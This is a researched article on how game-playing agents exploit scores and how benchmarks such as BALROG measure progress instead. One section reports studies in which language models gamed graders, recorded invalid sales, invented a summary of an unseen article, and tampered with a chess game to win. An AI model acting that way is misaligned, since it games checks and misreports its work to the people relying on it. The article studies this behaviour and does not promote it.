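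Many arcade games are mainly about points, but this agent was probably bad even at scoring points. Saunders and colleagues call its strategy a local optimum, meaning that small changes lower the score even though a very different strategy could raise it. An agent that accepted low scores on level 2 for long enough to learn the level should eventually earn more. The NetHack agent that rushed downstairs had a similar problem, since it collected early points and never learned to survive.

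Saunders and colleagues tried to prevent every death on level 1 by sharing control, much as OpenAI had suggested. A person watched a slowed-down game for four and a half hours and blocked any move about to kill the bird. The agent received a penalty whenever it attempted one. A neural network then learned to imitate the person's decisions and took over for the rest of training, which lasted 12 to 24 hours.

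The first version of this network worked well until, after 16 million frames, the agent found another way to die. It ran along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited there for the coyote. The network presumably failed to recognise the danger because the situation looked unlike its training examples. Deaths rose almost to the level of an agent with no supervision.

The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the network's 20,000 training examples, then retrained the network. Deaths fell to about one in 10,000 frames, compared with one in 200 for an unsupervised agent. The exploit was still possible in principle, because the agent only had to find another death that the network would miss.

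They also tried penalising deaths without blocking them. The penalty was larger than any total the agent could earn in a game, so dying on purpose could never be worthwhile. The agent still occasionally died on level 1, which shows that removing the incentive for a behaviour doesn't guarantee that a learning agent will stop it. In a similar test on Pong, the researchers traced the repeated mistakes to forgetting. Once the agent had learned to avoid a bad move, it stopped experiencing the consequences and had to make the mistake again to relearn them. The same may have happened in Road Runner.

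### Two ways to farm points in Q*bert

In Q*bert, the player completes a level by hopping between platforms to change their colour, while avoiding enemies. Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018), in *Back to Basics*, trained agents on it and seven other Atari games with an evolution strategy. In each round, their program made 798 slightly altered copies of a neural network, had each copy play, and combined the changes from the 50 with the highest scores. They judged each copy by its total score, so there was no discount factor. They also didn't use a limit on the size of individual rewards, which people sometimes use in reinforcement learning.

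One agent collected some points and then stopped trying to complete the level. Instead, it waited until an enemy was next to it and jumped off the platform, and the enemy followed. The agent lost a life, but killing the enemy earned enough points for a new one, so it could keep repeating this.

Another agent found a bug. After it completed the first level, it jumped around seemingly at random, and the game didn't move on to the second level. The platforms started to blink, and the agent gained close to a million points before it reached the time limit. The researchers didn't know why this happened.

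The agent couldn't trigger the bug reliably and scored low in 22 of its 30 test games. The other eight games must have contributed almost all of its average of 263,242 points. Two more training runs with the same method produced agents that averaged about 16,700 and 5,100. Someone who saw only the highest average might wrongly conclude that the method had mastered Q*bert.

Chrabaszcz and colleagues report no fix for either behaviour, although their limit of 25,000 steps per game kept the total scores finite. They present the high scores as novel solutions, which is reasonable if the goal is to score points but not if it is to clear levels, since both agents got stuck near the start.

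In their other games, pursuing the score didn't always lead to this. In Pong, their best agent won every test game 21–0. A match ends when one side reaches 21, so an agent can't keep collecting points. In Breakout, where the player destroys a wall with a ball, the best agent made a hole at one side and bounced the ball around behind the wall, which earned points quickly and also cleared the bricks. In Alien, by contrast, the agent picked up an item that made it invincible and waited where new enemies appeared to collect points for killing them. It didn't react when the invincibility ran out.

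### Letting enemies recover in StarCraft

Experiments with the strategy game StarCraft II show that researchers can't avoid the problem just by replacing these scores, which were meant for people, with a reward written especially for their agents.

StarCraft II has an in-game score that rises when a player mines resources and falls when the player loses units or buildings. *StarCraft II* (2017), a paper by Vinyals and colleagues, notes that this score correlates only partly with winning, and treats a win, tie or loss as the real reward. *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (2019), by Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, uses the same game for small battles in which a separate agent controls each unit. The goal is to win as many battles as possible, but the default reward also counts damage and kills.

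*SMAClite* (Michalski, Christianos and Albrecht, 2023) gives its agents a shared reward of one point for each point of health or shield they remove, 10 for each kill and 200 for winning. The software scales the total so that a perfect battle should be worth 20. The reward for damage gives untrained agents something to learn from before they can win, just as points do in NetHack.

Some enemies have shields that recover if nobody attacks them for a while. Samvelyan told Dharna and colleagues that the agents learned to earn more reward by sparing these enemies when they could have killed them, waiting for the shields to recover and then damaging them again. The researchers later patched the exploit.

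Michalski and colleagues saw something very similar when they built a simpler version of the challenge that doesn't need StarCraft II. In one battle, the enemy army includes a medivac, an aircraft that heals soldiers. The agents left the medivac until last, and even stopped shooting at damaged soldiers so that it could heal them. Their average reward was 24.63, 23% more than the supposed maximum.

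The remake had introduced this incentive by removing what looked like a mistake. Michalski and colleagues found that the original code calculated reward from the change in enemy health, so agents lost reward whenever an enemy healed. They considered this unfair, because the agents had done nothing wrong, and rewarded only damage instead. Suppose an enemy loses 50 points of health, heals 50 and loses 50 again. The rewards are then

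$$50 - 50 + 50 = 50$$

if healing counts against the agents, and

$$50 + 50 = 100$$

if it doesn't. Under the first rule, a round of healing and damage adds nothing, for the same reason that potential-based shaping avoids loops. Under the second, the agents can earn another 50 each time. (The first rule would also have made Samvelyan's shield exploit pointless, so the two accounts may describe different versions of the code.)

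The penalty for healing may have made the original version of the medivac battle harder to learn. The best learning algorithms barely reached 17.5 in it, and Michalski and colleagues suspect that losing reward through no fault of their own confused the agents during training. Better results in the remake may therefore reflect easier learning as well as the exploit.

The exploit may also not have done much harm in the remake. The agents killed the medivac in the end, so they seem to have only delayed winning, like the NetHack agent that camps first and tries to win later. In the original challenge, running out of time counts as a defeat, which limits how long it is worth waiting.

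Samvelyan and colleagues also offer a simpler reward of 1 for winning and −1 for losing, which removes any reason to let enemies recover. Jakob Foerster, another of the researchers, told Dharna and colleagues that in early experiments without rewards for damage, the agents' results improved only because they had learned to run out of the area where the software let them control their soldiers. StarCraft's built-in program then took over and fought quite well. Winning was the right thing to reward, but the software let the agents earn that reward without learning to fight, so the researchers changed how the boundary worked.

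### When repeating pays

In all these cases the agents found points they could earn more than once. The race had targets that reappeared, Road Runner let the agent replay a level, and the StarCraft enemies healed. NetHack keeps supplying new monsters, so an agent that stays in one place can also keep earning points.

Reaching the goal often earned an agent little compared with collecting easy points. CoastRunners gave no direct reward for progress, and an agent that moved on to level 2 in Road Runner earned less than one that stayed on level 1. But a large reward for the goal isn't always enough, as the 200 points for winning a StarCraft battle show. An agent can collect that reward later, so it gains by delaying if one more round of easy points is worth more than it loses by waiting.

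Designers can look for this problem before training. If a sequence of actions brings the game back to much the same situation and leaves the agent with more reward, the agent may learn to repeat it. To prevent this, designers could reward each target only once, or subtract reward when an enemy heals. They need to check the game as well as the scoring rule because, as Dharna and colleagues point out, the CoastRunners agent probably wouldn't have gone in circles on a course without a lagoon.

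We can't tell from these cases how often rewarding the score leads to unintended behaviour. Researchers wrote about them because the behaviour was surprising, and an agent that scores well by playing normally is less interesting to report.

### Learning from human play in Minecraft

One of OpenAI's suggestions for CoastRunners was to have the agent learn from people. OpenAI later tried this on a much larger scale in Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and craft them into tools. According to Dharna and colleagues, OpenAI first trained a neural network to imitate people using a huge collection of online videos, then trained it further by reinforcement learning, with rewards for obtaining items on the way to a diamond.

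The agent found a glitch. If it clicked on an item in the recipe book and closed the inventory quickly enough, the item appeared in its inventory without being made. The agent got the reward but couldn't use the item. Without a working crafting table, it failed to learn to make even a wooden pickaxe, an early step towards a diamond.

Another version of the agent, whose training had focused on the first few minutes of human games, avoided the glitch. People nearly always make a crafting table and simple tools in those minutes, so the researchers thought this agent already had a strong habit of crafting properly. Real tools then led to rewards the glitch couldn't provide.

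Human examples helped, but general experience of how people play was not enough. The agent also needed to be good at the particular steps that led to larger rewards. It had only learned to imitate people's actions, not to say what those actions were for.

### Language models in text games

A language model can explain that the point of a boat race is to finish, which looks like the common sense that OpenAI hoped agents would pick up from many games. When it plays a game, it may still choose the action that earns more points, particularly if its training rewarded points.

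MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark that Pan, Chan and colleagues released in 2023, tests a related conflict. It contains 134 choose-your-own-adventure games with more than half a million scenes, and agents earn points for achievements in the stories. The researchers used language models to label the scenes for harmful behaviour, such as deception and seeking power over others. Agents trained to collect points tended to behave more harmfully. Language models instructed to behave morally caused less harm but also tended to score lower.

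This failure differs from circling a lagoon. An agent that lies to earn an achievement may be making real progress in the story, but the score leaves out the harm done along the way. The results suggest that instructions can affect how a language model pursues points, though a conventional agent that learns only from reward has no instructions to follow.

*TextQuests* (Phan, Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) presents a later benchmark that records progress and harm separately. It uses 25 text adventures by Infocom, the company that made Zork. These games can take people more than 30 hours and require hundreds of precise actions. Each model plays every game twice, once with the official hints and once without, for up to 500 steps, and can see the full history of the game throughout.

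The benchmark measures progress by checkpoints, which are things a player must do to finish the game. If each checkpoint counts only once, a model can't improve its result by repeating an easy action. The harm score is based on particular harmful actions, averaged across the games. Having separate scores distinguishes a model that finishes a game harmlessly from one that does a lot of harm on the way.

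In August 2025, the models' main problem was getting through the games, and their failures came from poor memory and planning rather than point-chasing. They treated objects as picked up when they weren't, and repeated old actions as the history grew longer. In Wishbringer, most couldn't get back down a cliff they had climbed, although they only had to reverse their earlier directions. All the leading models struggled with the maze in Zork I.

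Models have improved a great deal since then, and GPT-6 Astra's win in NetHack shows that a language model can now play a very long game to its intended end. But TextQuests doesn't train models on points, so even a perfect result there wouldn't show that a model trained to collect points would ignore easy ones.

### Exploiting a test without training on it

Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) come closer to addressing this question in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*. They tested language models for specification gaming, another name for reward hacking, in eight settings, none of which is a game. The models didn't learn from the scores during the tests, so any tendency to exploit them had to come from earlier training or from the instructions.

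In one setting, the model works in sales and can't reach its quota with valid sales, but it can record invalid ones. In another, it has to complete several written tasks, one of which is in an empty file. The grading program checks only that each answer is in the right format. Claude Sonnet 3.7 read that program and then made up a summary of an article it had never seen.

In most settings, all the leading models exploited the scoring at least sometimes. Grok 4 did so most often, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 least often. These models date from 2025, so the rates may not apply to current ones.

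A multiple-choice test is the setting most like a game with misleading points. The instructions say that the grader will give the most points for a particular wrong answer, so a model that can identify the right answer has to choose between being correct and scoring well. The test still differs from CoastRunners because the model can take the points only once. And if the instructions mention only what the grader rewards, it may be unclear whether the points are what the user wants.

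Some of the other settings are less like games. There is no honest way to reach the sales quota, but a NetHack agent can always stop camping and look for the stairs. Inventing a summary is dishonest, whereas killing jackals is an ordinary part of NetHack. A model could avoid inventing summaries because it has learned to be honest, and still collect easy points.

### What training and instructions change

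Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of models to see what training does. The second model in each pair had gone through reinforcement learning to improve its reasoning, mostly on problems with answers that a program can check. In every pair, the second model exploited the tests more often than the first, by 32% to 170%. The average increase was 43% in the non-coding settings and 301% in the coding ones, which brought the coding rate to about four times the original.

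The larger increase in coding fits the idea that models repeat habits from training, since the training included many coding problems. But the researchers couldn't see whether the models had exploited tests during training. Part of the increase may also come from greater ability, because some earlier models couldn't get far enough in the harder tasks to exploit them. A low rate of exploitation therefore didn't always mean they were trying to do what the user wanted.

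All six models that the researchers tested at both low and high reasoning effort exploited the scoring more often at high effort, although the difference was within the margin of error for three of them. The pattern also varied between tasks. The two Claude models exploited the scoring at least as often with no reasoning as with a lot of it.

Direct instructions worked better. When the researchers told models not to use a specific exploit, the exploit rate fell for every model except Claude Sonnet 3.7, which already had a low rate. The rate fell nearly to zero in the sales setting but much less in the coding ones. But the researchers knew which exploit to forbid, and someone setting a new task usually wouldn't.

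Telling models to skip impossible tasks also helped in some cases. With that instruction, they invented an answer for the empty file in fewer than 3% of attempts, except for Grok 4, which did so in 7%. The same approach worked less well in coding, and for some models it made no difference or slightly increased the exploit rate.

Problems can also arise when the instructions name the goal. In a 2025 experiment by Bondarenko and colleagues, reasoning models were told to beat a strong chess program, and some tampered with the game instead of outplaying the program. They pursued the goal but broke the rules, like Suits's cheats, while the boat in the lagoon was more like a trifler. Telling a model to win may stop it from trifling but make it more likely to cheat.

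Understanding the aim therefore seems to help mainly because it lets people tell a model what they want in words. It doesn't by itself make a model prefer that aim to a higher score, and training that rewards the score can make it prefer the score. The evidence from games is still indirect. In Singh and colleagues' NetHack tests, Claude Opus 5.5 tried to raise its score by building up its character before going deeper, which is also a sensible way to make progress. A better test would put the same language model in a game like CoastRunners, tell it either to finish or to score, and then repeat the comparison after training it with points as the reward.

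## How far can a score be trusted to compare agents, and what measures have replaced it?

A score can mislead people about which agent is better even if nobody trained an agent to raise it. This is partly because researchers have to average scores over many games and compare the result with a baseline, and partly because of what earns points. For NetHack, the BALROG benchmark replaced the score with an estimate of how often people win after getting as far as the agent did. This is closer to the intended goal, but agents can still look better on it than they are.

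### Means and medians

Suppose three NetHack agents play ten games each.

| Agent | Scores | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Nine of 1,000 and one of 100,000 | 10,900 | 1,000 |
| B | Ten of 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| C | Six of 1,000 and four wins of 1,000,000 | 400,600 | 1,000 |

A has a higher mean score than B because of a single game. That mean is also unreliable. If A has a 10% chance of a huge score in each game, there is a 35% chance that it gets no huge scores in its next ten games, in which case its mean would drop to 1,000.

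By the median, B is the best of the three, and A and C are equal, although C won four games and A won none. (The 2021 NetHack Challenge counted wins before using the median, so C would have come first there.) Researchers can list every score if there are only ten games, and if there are thousands they can give a few percentiles, which would show that C sometimes does something B never does.

### Scores relative to a human

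Averaging over different games is harder, because a point in one is worth much more than a point in another. A perfect result in the Atari game Boxing is 100, while good agents score hundreds of thousands in Asterix. Researchers therefore usually convert each result to a human-normalised score,

$$100\% \times \frac{\text{agent's score} - \text{random score}}{\text{human's score} - \text{random score}},$$

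so that random play gets 0% and the chosen human gets 100%.

How an agent's score compares with human play depends heavily on which human is used. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) lists Breakout scores of 2 for random play, 30 for an ordinary gamer and 864 for the world record. Its learning agent, Dreamer, scored 384. On a scale where random play is 0%, that is 1,364% if the gamer's score is 100%, but 44% if the world record is 100%.

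The choice can even change which agent ranks first. The table uses scores from the same paper for Dreamer and another learning agent, MuZero, in two games.

| Agent and human baseline | Alien | Bowling | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuZero, ordinary gamer | 820% | 80% | 450% |
| Dreamer, ordinary gamer | 156% | 164% | 160% |
| MuZero, world record | 22% | 40% | 31% |
| Dreamer, world record | 4% | 82% | 43% |

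MuZero is better at Alien and Dreamer is better at Bowling, whether their scores are compared with the gamer's or with the human record. But the record is about 36 times as far above random play as the gamer's score in Alien, and only twice as far in Bowling. Switching to the record therefore shrinks the Alien results much more, which puts Dreamer ahead on the two games combined. The effect is unusually clear in these two games and may partly cancel out over a whole set.

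### Atari agents and world records

In 2019, researchers were calling Atari agents superhuman for outscoring ordinary players. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde, 2019) compared the agents with world records for 58 games instead. On the usual scale, the median record was about 4,400%, while Rainbow, then a leading agent, had a median of about 200%. On a scale set by the records, Rainbow's median was 4.2%, and it beat the record in two games.

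The mean of the records on the usual scale was 99,300%, more than twenty times the median, because a few games again dominated the average. Toromanoff and colleagues therefore preferred the median. When they calculated a mean, they capped scores at 200% of the record in any game that can go on forever.

They also found that results depended on when the software stopped a game. In Atlantis, a trained agent never dies, so it scores about six times as much in 30 minutes as in five. When they retrained Rainbow under stricter rules, it beat no human records in games of up to five minutes, one in games of up to 30 minutes and three with no limit. People had taken several hours to set the records, so a short limit made some of them impossible to beat. A short limit also made good agents hard to tell apart, because in some games they all survived until time ran out, with nearly the same score.

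Agents have improved a great deal since then. *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) lists two, Go-Explore and GDI-H3, with median scores just above 50% of the record. *Learnable Behavior Control* (2023) compares three later agents with the records game by game. Two of them beat the Alien record of 251,916, but none scored more than 62,000 in Berzerk, where the record is over a million. One agent scored 999,999 in Asterix, which counts as a failure because the record is 1,000,000.

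So Atari agents are no longer far behind the best people in general, though they still are in some games. World records have a weakness as a baseline too, because a record is somebody's best game ever, while researchers usually report an agent's average. An agent that averages 80% of the record may be playing better than the record holder usually does.

### How BALROG measures progress in NetHack

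NetHack has a further problem, which is that points may come from the wrong activities. Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2024), in *BALROG*, rejected the score because people win with anything from a few hundred thousand points to several million. (Low-scoring wins make the true range wider still.)

They took a large set of human games and recorded the deepest dungeon level each player reached, the highest experience level they reached and whether they ascended (won the game). For each dungeon level, they then calculated the share of players reaching it who went on to win. In a hypothetical example, if 1,000 players reached dungeon level 10 and 150 of them won, level 10 would be worth 15%. They did the same for experience levels.

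An agent gets whichever percentage is higher. If $d$ is its deepest dungeon level and $x$ its highest experience level, then

$$\text{progression} = \max\big(p_D(d),\ p_X(x)\big),$$

where $p_D$ and $p_X$ are the shares of people who won after reaching those levels. By definition, a character still on dungeon level 1 and at experience level 1 has a progression of 0%, and one that ascends has 100%. BartekCupial, in *NetHack Progression Metric*, gives the example of a character who reaches dungeon level 15, worth 30%, and experience level 12, worth 33%. Its progression is 33%.

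This measure has clear advantages over points. Killing a thousand jackals on the first floor raises progression only if it raises the character's experience level, which can't go above 30. The percentages also grow as survival gets harder. Practically every winner has to go through all the levels down to the Sanctum, so the number of winners who reached a given depth hardly changes from one level to the next, while the number of players who got that far keeps falling. A level is therefore worth more when fewer players reach it, whereas the points for depth stay at 50 a level until the twentieth.

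### Where the progression measure goes wrong

Most people who reach dungeon level 15 are skilled enough to have fought their way there and have picked up armour, weapons and experience, which is why 30% of them win. A character that digs straight down to level 15 at experience level 1 is also credited with 30%, although it will probably die within a few turns. In BartekCupial's example, also reaching experience level 12 adds only three percentage points.

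A better estimate would combine both levels by measuring how often people win after reaching dungeon level 15 at experience level 1. But few people get that deep at that experience level, so the estimate would be based on a handful of games.

The measure can also reward camping. Because it takes the higher of the two percentages, a character can raise its measured progress by gaining experience on the first floor, without descending. An expert who deliberately keeps the character's experience level low gets credit only for depth.

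The measure stops being useful near the end of the game. Once the character has reached the Sanctum, the deepest level reached can't increase, so progression stays the same while the character climbs back up with the Amulet and jumps to 100% only when it ascends. An agent that dies on the Astral Plane may get the same progression as one that dies beside the High Priest. This didn't matter for the first language models tested on the benchmark, but it would matter for comparing agents that can get the Amulet.

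The percentages also depend on which people played, just as Atari scores do. Suppose 80 beginners and 20 experts reach dungeon level 10, and 1% of the beginners and half of the experts go on to win. Reaching that level is worth 10.8%. If the data included only the experts' games, it would be worth 50%, and every agent that reached it would seem nearly five times better.

### Fourteen models, keystrokes and skills

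In September 2026, *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* reported NetHack results for 14 language models by score, progression and depth, so we can check how well the three measures agree. It tested whether models play better with ready-made skills. Models chose either single commands, such as a step east, or from 78 short programs that explore a level, fight a monster or put on armour. They played valkyries for up to 5,000 steps, with 64 games per model in each condition, or 32 for GPT-5.

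| Average over the 14 models | Single commands | Skills | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 83.9 | 318.3 | 3.8 |
| Progression | 0.69% | 1.98% | 2.9 |
| Deepest dungeon level | 1.19 | 2.88 | 2.4 |
| Games reaching level 4 | 1.3% | 28.6% | 21 |
| Games reaching level 6 | 0.1% | 11.7% | 105 |

Skills improve the results on every measure, but the ratio of improvement varies widely. The ratio for depth looks small mainly because the top floor counts as level 1. If we count the floors a character went down instead, the average rises about tenfold, from 0.19 to 1.88. The ratios for reaching a particular level grow with its depth, and level 8 has no ratio because no model got there with single commands. Comparing the averages themselves is safer than saying that one measure improved more than another.

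The score ratio also depends more on a single model than the progression ratio does. GPT-5 averaged 1,279 points with skills, 29% of the total for all 14 models. Without GPT-5, the score ratio falls from 3.8 to 3.4, while the progression ratio stays at 2.9.

### Do score and progression rank the models alike?

With skills, the two measures rank the models almost identically. GPT-5 comes first and Gemma3-4B last on both, and 89 of the 91 pairs of models are in the same order. The exceptions are Gemma-4-31B and Qwen-3.5-27B, which are second and third, and two of the weakest models. Both differences are well within the margin of error.

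This is good evidence that the score is a usable measure for agents like these, but it doesn't show that either measure is right. Killing monsters raises both the score and a character's experience level, and going deeper also raises both, so we should expect the two measures to agree for a character in its first few levels. Also, nobody had trained the models on NetHack points for this comparison, so they had no special reason to camp.

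Depth sometimes ranks agents differently from progression and score. With single commands, Gemma-4-31B came second by progression and third by score, but joint tenth by depth. Its average depth was 1.05, so it hardly ever left the first floor, and its progression of 1.45% must have come almost entirely from experience levels. Qwen-3.5-27B went deeper, to 1.59 on average, but had a lower progression of 1.31%. BALROG's progression measure, like the score, can therefore rank an agent highly even when it barely descends.

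The researchers also trained two of the models, using the change in score as the reward. The table compares Qwen-3.5-4B after training with single commands to the untrained model with skills.

| Qwen-3.5-4B | Score | Progression | Deepest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained, single commands | 335 | 1.94% | 1.54 |
| Untrained, skills | 216 | 1.49% | 2.45 |

The trained model did better than the untrained one on score and progression but worse on depth. It had presumably become a better fighter, which is necessary for winning, but it still spent most of its games near the entrance. We can't tell from these numbers whether it was closer to winning. With skills, training on the score raised all three measures, and the model reached level 5.51 on average.

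### Milestones and achievements

Another approach is to list milestones on the way to the goal and count how many an agent reaches. Crafter, a simplified version of Minecraft that is also part of BALROG, has 22 achievements, from collecting wood to collecting a diamond. Paglieri and colleagues score each game by the share of these achievements the agent completes. GPT-4o averaged 33%, or about seven achievements.

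Each achievement counts only once, so an agent gains nothing by repeating it. But drinking water counts as much as finding a diamond, so two agents can have the same total after doing very different things. Giving the diamond more weight would help, but somebody would have to decide how much more, just as game designers had to decide how many points to award.

Reporting each milestone separately avoids having to weight them against each other. With skills, GPT-5 reached dungeon level 4 in 84% of its NetHack games, level 6 in 54% and level 8 in 25%, so a reader can see where its games tend to end. It also entered the Gnomish Mines in 47%. The Mines don't lead to the Amulet, and going there helps some characters but is a detour for others. Milestones also don't record the character's condition on arrival, so an agent that rushes downward gets credit for the deep ones as easily as it earns progression.

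The number of achievements an agent earns depends on how long it can play. Entropic Thoughts, a blog that tests language models on text adventures, gave each model a fixed amount of money to spend. Claude 4.5 Sonnet does well without a budget limit, but it is so expensive that 15 cents doesn't buy enough turns to achieve anything. Grok 4.1 Fast got many more turns from the same budget. A ranking by achievements under that budget is therefore partly a ranking by price, which is useful to someone paying for the model but misleading as a comparison of playing skill.

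### Best games, average games and wins

A leaderboard that counts only an agent's best game also distorts comparisons, because the best result tends to rise with the number of attempts. An agent with a 10% chance of getting lucky in each game has a 41% chance of at least one lucky game in five attempts and a 99.5% chance in fifty.

iwhalen's *Leaderboard* is a small, experimental ranking of programs that play Rogue. Each program plays the same dungeon five times for ten minutes, and its rank depends on the most gold it collects in any one game. The hand-written program Rog-O-Matic got 923 gold, and the best language model listed, DeepSeek V4 Flash, got 23. Luck can't easily explain a gap that large, but it could reverse a small one. The ranking also doesn't show whether any program got closer to the Amulet.

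The same question applies to BALROG's NetHack results. Wizwand, a site that collects benchmark results, lists a progression of 6.8%. GPT-6 Astra's 20.61% comes from the best of its five games, so its average must be between 4.1%, if the other four scored zero, and 20.61%, if all five scored the same. Models have clearly improved, but comparing 20.61% with o1-preview's 2024 average of 1.57% doesn't show a thirteenfold improvement.

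According to Epoch AI's *BALROG*, the benchmark runs each task between 5 and 25 times, and five runs are few even for estimating an average. o1-preview's average NetHack progression had a standard error of 0.40 percentage points, a quarter of its value. BALROG also averages results from its six games into one overall score, so a model whose NetHack progression rose from 1.5% to 7.5% would gain only one percentage point overall. It might gain more from solving a few more simple navigation tasks.

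Of these measures, only the win rate directly records the intended goal, though the players' Z-score is also based on wins. Camping or rushing raises the win rate only if it leads to wins. But estimating the win rate takes many games. An agent that wins 45% of the time has a 5% chance of winning none of five games, so a short test can miss even a very strong player.

GPT-6 Astra ascended on its third attempt, which leaves its win rate highly uncertain. An agent that wins 1% of its games has a 3% chance of winning at least once in three attempts, and one that wins 80% has a 4% chance of losing the first two. Either case would be somewhat surprising, but any win rate between them is quite possible. The win does establish that the model can ascend, which no progression below 100% could have shown.

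### When to report the score, and what to put beside it

In a game where the goal is to score points, the score is the right measure to report, along with enough detail about its spread that one lucky game doesn't decide the comparison. In NetHack, the score is a reasonable measure of weak agents that weren't trained or designed to collect points. For example, ranking the 14 models by score gave nearly the same order as ranking them by progression. Researchers also need the score to compare new agents with older ones, because many earlier papers report little else. The score is much less informative for agents trained on points, for entries in a contest that ranks by points, and for any agent good enough to win.

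For any agent, readers need the number of games, the number of wins (even if it is zero), the character played and the step limit. For NetHack, the most useful measures to add are depth and experience level. A high score on dungeon level 1 suggests a camper, and reaching a great depth at experience level 1 suggests a rusher, like the Claude character that died on dungeon level 11 with 576 points.

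Researchers should report dungeon level and experience level together for each game, since separate averages can hide both camping and rushing. Suppose an agent camps in half its games, dying on dungeon level 1 at experience level 8, and rushes in the other half, dying on dungeon level 11 at experience level 1. Its averages are dungeon level 6 and experience level 4.5, which suggest balanced play even though it didn't play that way in any game.

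## What other rewards have been tried, and have agents exploited them too?

Researchers have tried limiting the size of each reward, rewarding exploration, learning a reward from a language model or from expert players, and rewarding agents for reaching a single landmark. These alternatives fix some of the score's problems, but agents have exploited some of them too. For example, an agent rewarded for finding NetHack's Oracle learned to eat a hallucinogenic corpse and wait until another monster looked like the Oracle.

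### Clipping Atari rewards

The simplest change keeps the score but limits how much any one gain counts. DQN, the agent that made Atari games a standard test in 2015, clipped every reward to between −1 and 1 because it had to learn many games with the same settings. In Pong, no reward is larger than 1, while eating one ghost in Ms. Pac-Man can earn 1,600 points. Large rewards cause large changes to a neural network, which can undo what it has already learned.

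In *Learning values across many orders of magnitude*, van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues (2016) measured the typical size of these changes on 57 games. Without clipping, the size varied between games by a factor of more than a million, so no single learning speed could suit them all. Clipping reduced the variation to a factor of about ten thousand.

But clipping also changes the agent's objective. *On Inductive Biases in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) points out that if every reward is at least 1, a clipped agent maximises how often it gets a reward, regardless of size. *Observe and Look Further* (Pohlen, Piot and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a bowling game with a single throw, where knocking down one pin earns the same clipped reward of 1 as knocking down all ten.

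Clipping rewards changes how agents play. In Ms. Pac-Man, van Hasselt and colleagues' clipped agent did not favor ghosts over pellets, while an unclipped one learned to chase ghosts and scored more. In Time Pilot, the clipped agent scored more in the long run by playing more safely. It ignored the mothership and shot at anything that moved, while the unclipped agent quickly shot the mothership, which earns many points and leads to the next level. Both agents had a discount factor of 0.99, so neither looked more than a dozen or so seconds ahead, and the unclipped one took the large reward without accounting for the harder level that followed.

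According to *Return-based Scaling* (2021), clipping often works well on Atari because many of the games happen to suit an agent that just counts rewards. NetHack doesn't suit such an agent, because a new floor normally earns 50 points, as much as a dozen jackals, but after clipping it would earn 1, the same as one jackal. Strict clipping would therefore make camping more attractive than the raw score does. The gentler function that Küttler and colleagues used keeps most of the difference, giving 0.04 for a jackal and 0.46 for a new floor.

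### Keeping the points at full size

Researchers have since found ways to train stably without clipping. One is Pop-Art, by van Hasselt and colleagues, which leaves the rewards alone and rescales the future-reward values that the network learns to predict. It tracks the average and spread of those values, and whenever it changes the scale, it adjusts the network's last layer to keep the predictions the same. The unclipped agent did at least as well as the clipped one on 32 of 57 games. Its median improvement was 0.4%, but very large gains on a few games raised the mean to 34%.

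The benefit was clearer when one agent had to learn all 57 games at once. In *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (2018), a standard agent's median score was about 60% of the human level with clipping and close to 0% without it. With Pop-Art, its median was 110% with clipping and 101% without.

Pohlen and colleagues instead squash the agent's estimate of its total future reward. For a total of $z$, they use

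$$h(z) = \text{sign}(z)\left(\sqrt{|z|+1} - 1\right) + 0.01z.$$

A total of 100 becomes about 10, and a total of 10,000 becomes about 199, so larger totals still count for more. This became the usual approach for unclipped Atari rewards, according to *Adapting to Reward Progressivity via Spectral Reinforcement Learning* (2021).

Pohlen and colleagues prove that squashing leaves the best policy unchanged if actions have no random effects. When they do, squashing can make an agent too cautious. Suppose one action always earns 90 points, and another earns 10,000 points one time in a hundred and otherwise nothing. The gamble earns more on average, at 100 points, but its average squashed value is about 2, compared with 9.4 for the safe action. In NetHack, where going deeper is often a gamble, this could be another reason for agents to stay on the upper levels.

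All these methods help an agent learn from points, whatever the points are awarded for. In CoastRunners, an agent can still circle the lagoon collecting points instead of finishing the race, whether it receives the points at full size or clipped to 1.

### Rewarding new sights

Another approach encourages exploration by rewarding the agent for finding something new, but it is hard to decide what counts as new. Dharna and colleagues describe an experiment by Whidden in which an agent playing Pokémon Red got a reward whenever the screen looked different enough from every screen it had stored. The agent soon left the starting room, but it then stopped in the first town, where the moving flowers, water and passers-by kept producing new combinations on the screen. Staying there was an easier way to earn rewards than walking to the next town. Whidden fixed this by requiring a larger difference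 before a screen counted as new.

This is even harder in NetHack. Küttler and colleagues expected rewards for novelty or surprise to be insufficient there, because an agent constantly encounters situations it has never seen before. The results so far mostly support this expectation. *BeBold* (2020) rewards an agent for moving from familiar situations into unfamiliar ones. It did well on several of the NLE's tasks, but neither it nor any method it was compared with found the Oracle. Klissarov and colleagues tried three novelty rewards and found that none significantly improved game score, though one helped agents reach the second floor.

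### The proposal to reward each new square

*Revisiting The NetHack Learning Environment*, the 2026 post that criticised the score for being unlimited, proposes giving the agent 1 for each map square it sees for the first time, as in the NLE's Scout task, and a flat bonus for ascending. Since the dungeon has a limited number of squares, the agent can't collect this reward forever. Once it has seen everything else, the only way to earn more is to reach the Astral Plane and win.

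The post also considers BALROG's progression measure but finds it too sparse to train on. New squares, by contrast, are plentiful, and an agent starts finding them in its first few steps.

The post's evidence for the new reward is mostly the agent already mentioned, which didn't linger on the early floors. The post also reports a modest increase in the number of squares seen, but this came from changes to what the agent could observe and do, such as letting it read menus. It doesn't test whether the new reward is better than the score. Nobody has yet used the new reward to train an agent that wins.

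### Does a finite reward lead to winning?

NetHack generates each level at random when the character first arrives, then keeps it for the rest of the game. A level has at most 21 rows and 79 columns, or 1,659 squares, and a game has fewer than a hundred levels, so the total reward for exploration can't exceed about 166,000. This limit holds only if the software records which squares it has already rewarded, because a scroll of amnesia can make a character forget a map and discover it again.

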